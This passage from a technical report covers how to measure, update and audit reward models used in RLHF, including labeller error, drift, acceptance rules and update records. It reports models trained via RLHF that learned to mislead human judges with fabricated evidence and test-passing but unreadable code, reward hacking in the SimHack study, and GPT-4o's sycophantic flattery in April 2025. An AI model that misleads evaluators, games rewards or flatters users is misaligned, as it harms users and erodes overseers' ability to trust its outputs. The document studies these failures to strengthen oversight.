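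Once enough pairs have repeated labels to estimate $q$, labelling new pairs once each is a more efficient way to measure average accuracy than labelling the same pairs again. If three labellers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, but 3,000 pairs with one label each still give a more precise average than 1,000 pairs with three.

The correction can greatly overestimate the evaluator's accuracy if labellers and the evaluator tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the evaluator is wrong on 30% of pairs, labellers are wrong on 25%, and both are wrong on 15%, twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. They then agree on 75% of pairs, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% when the evaluator's true accuracy is 70%. Shared mistakes are likely if the evaluator learned from the same labellers, since it may have picked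 up biases such as a preference for longer answers.

The formula also does not apply when people disagree about the standard itself. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) examined experts' ratings of how safely models respond to people in distress. The intraclass correlation for how well a response respected boundaries was 0.087, so about 9% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between responses. Experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. By the formula, an average would need about 42 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8, but according to the paper, averages reflect no rater's actual judgement. In such cases, the developer should report the evaluator's agreement with each group of experts separately.

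Wu's main experiment raises another doubt about human labels. After participants had chosen between two responses, the next page sometimes showed the rejected one as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of 200 such trials. This suggests that asking labellers to explain or confirm their choices is a poor way to detect mistakes. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because the swap didn't affect the original choices and participants could no longer see both responses.

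### When the new responses are harder to judge

Labellers' accuracy can fall as the policy changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether answers that models gave before and after RLHF were correct. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests.

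| Task and reward used in training | Human error rate before | After | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote less readable programs that still passed the tests people usually tried.

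A fall in labellers' accuracy can look exactly like a fall in the evaluator's. If the evaluator stays 80% accurate while labellers' accuracy falls from 68.7% to 54.3%, as in the programming task, agreement between them falls from 61% to 53%. This again assumes that the evaluator and the labellers make mistakes independently. If the new responses mislead both in the same way, agreement could rise instead.

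Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task's reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable, which left it little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to persuade. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it.

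In a reply published with a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team said that truncated inputs are common in practice and that people with limited time can't check long passages either. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original measurements are still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model's answers, but weak evidence of how much a well-built training run would cause this.

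A developer can check for the problem by having experts rejudge a random part of the sample without time limits, or by including questions with known answers. Either method estimates $q$ for the current responses, where it may be lower than for earlier ones. Having labellers work out their own answer first may also help. In a small test in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model judge that did this accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, although people may not benefit as much.

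### Separating the causes of drift

When agreement between the evaluator and human labellers falls, the policy's outputs, the evaluator or the human standard may have changed. We propose a design that measures all three. The developer mixes stored pairs from an earlier policy with new pairs from the current one, then randomly assigns each pair to two labellers, one following the old instructions and the other following the new. The old and updated evaluators then score every pair, which requires no further human work.

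The table shows invented results, already corrected for labelling errors.

| Responses | Instructions | Old evaluator's accuracy | Updated evaluator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80% | 78% |
| Old | New | 72% | 77% |
| New | Old | 70% | 75% |
| New | New | 61% | 76% |

The old evaluator loses 10 points when only the outputs change, 8 when only the instructions change, and 19 when both change. The update recovers 15 of those 19 points. The updated evaluator loses 2 points on old responses under the old instructions, which is harmless if the developer has abandoned those instructions.

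All the labelling takes place in the same period, so tired or newly hired labellers affect every row. The developer can check whether the labellers have changed by comparing the original labels with the new labels for old responses under the old instructions. The developer should also estimate $q$ separately for each row, since new responses may be harder to judge.

If the labels contain no errors, measuring all eight rates to within 5 percentage points at 95% joint confidence takes 1,154 pairs per row, or 4,616 labels in total. If labellers are right 75% of the time, it takes four times as many, plus the labels needed to estimate $q$. The design therefore suits a major update better than a weekly check.

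### A rule for accepting an update

The rule below is also an original proposal, built from standard statistical tests. Before collecting any labels, the developer fixes the instructions, the sample sizes and the largest acceptable loss on old responses. An updated evaluator then replaces the current one only if it meets all these conditions:

1. The test labels are fresh, and neither evaluator has used them for fitting or tuning.
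2. On the current policy's responses, the lower 95% confidence bound on the improvement in accuracy is above zero.
3. On old responses, judged by the current standard, the same kind of bound rules out a loss larger than the limit.

The old responses matter because a policy that restarts from the reference will produce similar responses again, and because an update to the evaluator can reopen a loophole that an earlier update closed.

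People need to label only the pairs on which the two evaluators choose differently, since the others don't affect the comparison. Suppose the evaluators differ on 20% of new pairs, and labellers side with the updated one in 240 of 400 such pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound on the updated evaluator's share is 53.9%, so it passes the second condition. Independent labelling errors shrink a measured improvement but don't reverse it if labellers do better than chance, so the developer doesn't need to know $q$ for this step.

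The third condition does require $q$. If the evaluators differ on 10% of old pairs and labellers side with the updated one in 245 of 500 of those pairs, its true share could be as low as 43.5%, an apparent loss of 1.3 points. If labellers are right 75% of the time, the actual loss could be 2.6 points, so the update would fail under a 2-point limit. With the same 49% share in 937 pairs, it would pass.

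An unacceptable update violates the second or third condition, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing both. Over 20 updates, it would be unsurprising to accept one by mistake. Reducing the chance to 0.25% per update keeps the chance of any such mistake across all 20 below 5%, but doubles the number of labels needed.

Reusing test labels breaks this guarantee. If a developer tries 20 useless updates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Choosing among versions by their test results is a way of tuning to the test labels, even if nobody fits a model to them. After deciding whether to accept an update, the developer can use the labels for training and collect new ones for the next test.

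Accuracy on pairs can also miss serious damage. Wu trained reward models on preference data with some of the labels randomly swapped. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the average score difference between better and worse responses halved at about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A more demanding test would take each evaluator's highest-scoring response out of 64 to the same prompt and have people compare the two. This concentrates the labels on the responses that training is most likely to promote.

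### How long a check lasts

Training changes the policy as soon as it resumes, so a developer needs to know how quickly the evaluator's error rate could rise. A simple bound follows from comparing the policy after further training with the one that wrote the test sample. Let $z$ be a prompt with a pair of responses, and let $e(z)$ be 1 if the evaluator misjudges it and 0 otherwise. If no pair has become more than $M$ times likelier, then

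$$\sum_z P_{\mathrm{new}}(z)\,e(z) \;\le\; M \sum_z P_{\mathrm{old}}(z)\,e(z),$$

so the error rate is at most $M$ times what it was. An error rate of 2% can rise to at most 6% if $M$ is 3. If the developer knows only that no single response has become more than three times likelier, a pair may have become nine times likelier, and the limit is 18%.

The worst case happens when training moves towards exactly the pairs the evaluator misjudges, as in the earlier three-response example, where the share of misjudged responses rose 50-fold.

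A few pairs usually exceed any chosen $M$. Even if the evaluator is wrong about all of them, the new error rate is at most $M$ times the old rate plus the share of new pairs above $M$. For example, if the old rate is 2%, $M$ is 3, and 4% of new pairs are above $M$, the new error rate is at most 10%. The developer can estimate the share of new pairs above $M$ without human labels, by sampling from the new policy and calculating each response's probability under both policies.

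This guarantee runs out quickly for long responses. A pair of 50-token responses becomes three times likelier once every token is about 1.1% more probable, which may take only a few updates. The evaluator often stays accurate for much longer than the guarantee lasts, because its errors needn't be concentrated in the pairs that have become likelier, but a developer who counts on this is relying on experience rather than on the bound.

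A limit on KL divergence doesn't limit $M$. In the earlier example, the KL divergence was only 0.15, yet one response became ten million times more likely, and no sample of realistic size would have included it before the change. If the KL divergence is very small, Pinsker's inequality limits how much the error rate can rise. At 0.02 per response, or 0.04 per pair, it can't rise by more than about 14 percentage points.

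A low rate of exploitation at the check is also a poor guide to how long training will stay safe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the solutions were hacks. Some policies that rarely hacked at the start reached that point sooner than policies that hacked more often. The timing also varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each, and between repeated runs with identical settings.

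Their simulator learns from a few runs of a small model and predicts when hacking will become dominant in a larger one. Across eight new training set-ups, its predictions of the median step at which this happens were off by about 11%. It also predicts the step by which hacking would dominate in 20% of runs, so a developer could schedule the next human check well before then. This approach would work only for exploits that a program can already detect, and only while training uses problems from the collection the simulator learned from.

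## What records make a sequence of evaluator updates auditable?

A sequence of evaluator updates is auditable if an outsider can find out which evaluator produced a given score, which labels shaped that evaluator and why it replaced the previous one, and can rerun the comparison between the two. If a developer keeps only the latest reward model, outsiders can't check whether it followed a sound acceptance rule, even if it did.

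Developers also need these records to diagnose problems. Suppose a policy starts flattering users in the ninth round of training. The cause may be a batch of labels from the third round, a change in the labellers' instructions in the sixth, or a new scoring term in the eighth. Without the earlier evaluators and their data, the developer can only guess which change to undo.

### The record for one update

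The table shows what a record of one update could contain. The format is an original proposal and the entries are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Version 9, replacing version 8, with hashes of the parameters, prompt template and scoring code |
| Evaluator's input | The prompt and the final response, without the policy's reasoning |
| Policy sampled | The checkpoint saved at step 4,000 of round 8 |
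| Sampling rule | Two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, drawn at random from last month's traffic |
| Labellers | 38 people using version 5 of the instructions; on 500 pairs judged twice, they agreed 63% of the time |
| Training data | 6,000 pairs added, 450 dropped because the two responses differed greatly in length |
| Test on current responses | The versions disagreed on 400 of 2,000 pairs, and labellers sided with version 9 on 240 |
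| Test on old responses | The versions disagreed on 937 of 9,370 pairs, and labellers sided with version 9 on 460 |
| Decision | Two named people accepted the update; one tester's objection to the tone is attached, with their reply |
| Reversal | Version 8 and the last policy trained against it remain in storage |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer gives an outsider hashes of the instructions, sample sizes and acceptance limits before labelling starts, the outsider can later confirm that nobody adjusted them to suit the results. The hashes can't show that the files were accurate to begin with.

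The record also has to include the candidates that failed. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether the accepted update passed on its merits or by luck. It has to include dropped data too, because removing pairs of responses with very different lengths, as Meta did for its character chat model, changes what the reward model learns, just as adding pairs does.

The records should include the evaluator's input, even though it may seem obvious. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI discovered only afterward that some of its graders had received the policies' reasoning as input, and notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models.

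If version 9 of an evaluator is a bad update, restoring version 8 undoes only part of the harm, because the policy has already trained on version 9's scores. Wolf and colleagues found that a better reward model may not repair such a policy. The developer therefore also needs the earlier policy and a list of anything else produced using version 9's scores, such as filtered training data for another model.

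Saving every version of the evaluator is impractical if it changes constantly. At one update for every 64 labels, as in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, 200,000 labels produce 3,125 versions. The developer could instead save a copy every hundred updates and log the labels in order, so that an auditor can recompute the versions in between, at least approximately. Each score in the training log would include the number of the update that produced it. In a system such as DeepSeek-V4, the policy acts as its own judge, so its checkpoints also have to serve as the evaluator's versions.

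### Anchor responses

Raw scores from two versions of a reward model aren't comparable, because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change how well they fit the labelled comparisons. The scale can change as well. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared an openly released reward model with a later version trained on additional data. Scores ran from −6.9 to 7.1 in the earlier version and from −8.5 to 6.2 in the later one, so a score of 6.5 would have been near the top of the earlier range but above every score from the later version.

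A developer can work around this by having every version of the evaluator score the same fixed set of stored responses, called anchors. Here is one prompt with three anchors.

| Response | Version 8 | Version 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Anchor B | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| Anchor C | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| New response | 2.5 | 5.4 |

The update raises the new response's raw score by 2.9 and the anchors' average by 3.1, so the response's score relative to the anchors falls from +0.5 to +0.3.

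If version 9 had instead scored the anchors at 4, 6 and 8, it would have doubled the gaps between them, which has the same effect on training as halving β. The developer could then rescale the scores or change β, and should record which it did. If version 9 had scored them at 4, 6 and 5, it would have put B above C, which neither a shift nor a positive rescaling can do. People should then judge B against C.

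Each prompt needs several anchors. With only one, a changed opinion of that particular response looks exactly like a shift in the zero point.

How two evaluators differ on the anchors can be a poor guide to how they differ elsewhere. In the earlier length example, suppose one version scores a summary at $2x$ and the other at the true reward, $4x - x^2$, where $x$ is the length in hundreds of words. On anchors of 50, 100 and 150 words, the two versions' scores differ by less than 0.2 after subtracting each version's average. A 350-word summary scores 5 points above the anchors' average under the first version and about 1.1 points below it under the second. Anchors drawn from the starting policy would miss this disagreement, so the developer should add some from each new policy while keeping the old ones.

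Anchors also don't show an error that both versions share, or a change in the human standard, unless people judge the anchors again. If the anchors get into the reward model's training data, their scores may stay accurate while the scores of similar responses drift.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

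The update had changed the evaluator. OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mixture of reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

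The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Changes that look harmless separately can still do harm together if their effects add up. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 1 point under the old mixture, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one of them leaves the candid answer 0.6 ahead, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

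OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published guidelines for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

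Those positive signals were not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in user trials, so the trial partly measured the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get. Ratings from new users don't remove this problem, because they have the same bias as the old ones. An update record that listed the sources of both the training labels and the test labels would have made the overlap obvious.

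The acceptance rule for evaluator updates might not have stopped this one, even if labellers had applied the Model Spec instead of their own tastes. Suppose candour and flattery conflict in 5% of pairs, and switching to the new mixture lowers accuracy on those pairs from 80% to 40%. If it raises accuracy on the rest from 75% to 79%, overall accuracy still improves by 1.8 points, and with enough labels the update passes.

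The rule most likely to have caught it would require a separate test, with its own limit, for each behaviour that the developer's specification discourages, whenever the reward signals or their weights change. For sycophancy, the developer would collect pairs of candid and agreeable answers and check how often the old and new mixtures of reward signals score the candid one higher, which can be done before any training. At the very least, the rule would have shown that the developer had no test for sycophancy.

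Records alone probably wouldn't have prevented the release, since OpenAI knew about the testers' doubts and went ahead. But records could have made the cause easier to find. A week after the release, OpenAI could say only that each change "may have played a part". If the reward signals and a set of responses are stored, an investigator can remove one signal at a time and see how the ranking of the responses changes. Isolating the effect of memory would require further tests of the model itself.

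OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try certain models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The first promise directly addresses the decision OpenAI got wrong, but it still relies on someone noticing that a model feels off and on managers taking that person seriously. All these commitments concern releases of the trained model, so they don't by themselves require OpenAI to test the reward signals before training begins.

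### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that tracks a system's objective as it changes. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, the intent behind the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, the implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. An earlier paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented the idea as a complement to model cards, which describe trained models, and datasheets, which describe datasets.

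Several questions in a Reward Report concern evaluator updates. The developer has to state whether the reward combines several terms and how their scaling was chosen. The developer also has to state whether they have reweighted, filtered or discarded data, which measures stay outside the reward for use in oversight, and which cases of reward hacking are already known. The maintenance section sets a schedule for revising the report and names events that would trigger an earlier revision, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold. It ends with a changelog that gives the date and reason for each update. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between Reward Reports and other documentation for machine learning.

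Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Their report on it, prepared with its designers, raises questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, who can veto its public operation, and what outputs would make the designers take it offline.

For the GPT-4o update, the question about scaling would have required OpenAI to write down how much weight it gave thumbs-up ratings and why. The question about oversight measures might have led someone to notice that user approval was now part of the reward and so less useful as an independent check. But a Reward Report consists mostly of written answers and doesn't require the developer to keep old evaluators working or store the test pairs, so an outsider could read the reasons for an update and still be unable to rerun the comparison. A developer could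 use a Reward Report to explain the whole sequence of updates and attach a technical record for each one.

### Auditing what the labels taught

Overall accuracy does not show what an update taught the reward model to reward. Revel and colleagues measured this for the two versions of their 435-million-parameter reward model. Both versions were trained on three datasets about general tasks, such as summarising, and the later version was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

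GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, marked every text in that collection for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \text{error}.$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and the constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the prompt. Revel and colleagues call the coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient β, the feature's imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 before the update to 2.09 after it, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

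Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes $\alpha_i$ but not the imprints, so the imprints avoid one of the two problems with raw scores. They still depend on the scale of the scores. The fall for eloquence could partly reflect smaller gaps between scores in general, but positive rescaling preserves sign, so it cannot turn −0.85 into 2.09. The imprints are also only associations. If eloquent answers tend to be more accurate, a reward model that scores only accuracy may show an imprint for eloquence, unless accuracy is one of the features.

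The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. It fell from 43% to 26%. Behind this improvement were changes in both directions:

| Before the update | After the update | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% |
| Right | Right | 48% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% |

"Right" here means that the reward model's choice matches the human label. The update reversed about 13,000 choices that had matched, and a record of only the overall 17-point gain would not show these reversals. An auditor would want to read a sample of those pairs to see whether they have something in common.

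Some of the reversals may be improvements, because the labels contain errors. When GPT-4 Turbo preferred one response, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions did, 47% of those that the update reversed, and 34% of those where neither version did. If labellers pick the better response 75% of the time, as one estimate for this dataset suggests, even a perfect evaluator would disagree with about 25% of the labels. An alignment resistance of 26% is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the reward model. The two language models could also share a bias, and Revel and colleagues caution that some of the feature labels change with the model that assigns them.

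The method would suit an update like OpenAI's. If the features included agreement and flattery, comparing the old and new reward mixtures would show whether their imprints had grown. However, the method only covers features that someone has thought to include.

### What outside rules ask for

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the training process, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. A provider could reasonably describe its reward model under these headings, but the annex doesn't require a separate entry for each evaluator version or a comparison between versions.

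OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the EU's AI code of practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, for risks from circumventing oversight, to some that it has deployed internally. A reward model used only to score training responses probably falls outside that scope, except where it affects the risks of a covered model.

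Annual audits under Illinois's SB 315 are due to begin in 2028. A developer that updates its reward model weekly, as Anthropic did in 2022, makes about 50 updates between audits, and an auditor could reconstruct them only from records made at the time.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

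The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends reviewing training datasets, tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and keeping automated graders from seeing the policy's reasoning. OpenAI also recommends storing transcripts of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them later. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including its use for scoring, so that they can remove its effects.

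Of these guidelines, that last one is the closest to a record of evaluators. An investigator could use it to find which runs a faulty grader had scored. Tuning a grader is also an evaluator update, so it would be useful to require comparing the tuned grader with its predecessor on human-labelled responses.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. A developer can update an evaluator many times during the research stage, so these reviews would not necessarily examine each update.

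### Labeller privacy and secret tests

To recalculate disagreement between labellers, an auditor needs to know which labels came from the same person. Random codes can link a person's labels without naming them, but their choices about politics, religion or health may still reveal their views. With about 40 contractors, as in the InstructGPT project, a breakdown by country, age and language could easily identify someone. User ratings are even more sensitive because the rated conversation may contain private details. The developer could publish only totals for large groups and let an auditor examine individual labels on the developer's computers.

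People may also ask a company to delete their data, and once it does, nobody can refit the old reward model exactly. The record should then give the number of deleted labels and how removing them changed the test results. If the developer may lawfully keep the old evaluator, an auditor can still rerun it on the remaining pairs.

Publishing the test pairs and anchors would make checking easier, but developers could then train on them, deliberately or by accident. A reward model could then score the published pairs correctly while its accuracy on other responses stayed the same or fell. Keeping the tests secret avoids this, but the public would have to trust whoever holds them.

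As a workable compromise, the developer can first give the auditor the hash of the finished evaluator. The auditor then chooses the random seed that selects the test prompts, and people label the resulting pairs. Because the sample is drawn after the evaluator is fixed, the developer can't tune the evaluator to it. Once the decision is final, the auditor can publish the pairs that contain no private material, and the next update gets a new sample. The anchors have to stay the same across versions, so the auditor should keep most of them private and publish a few as examples.
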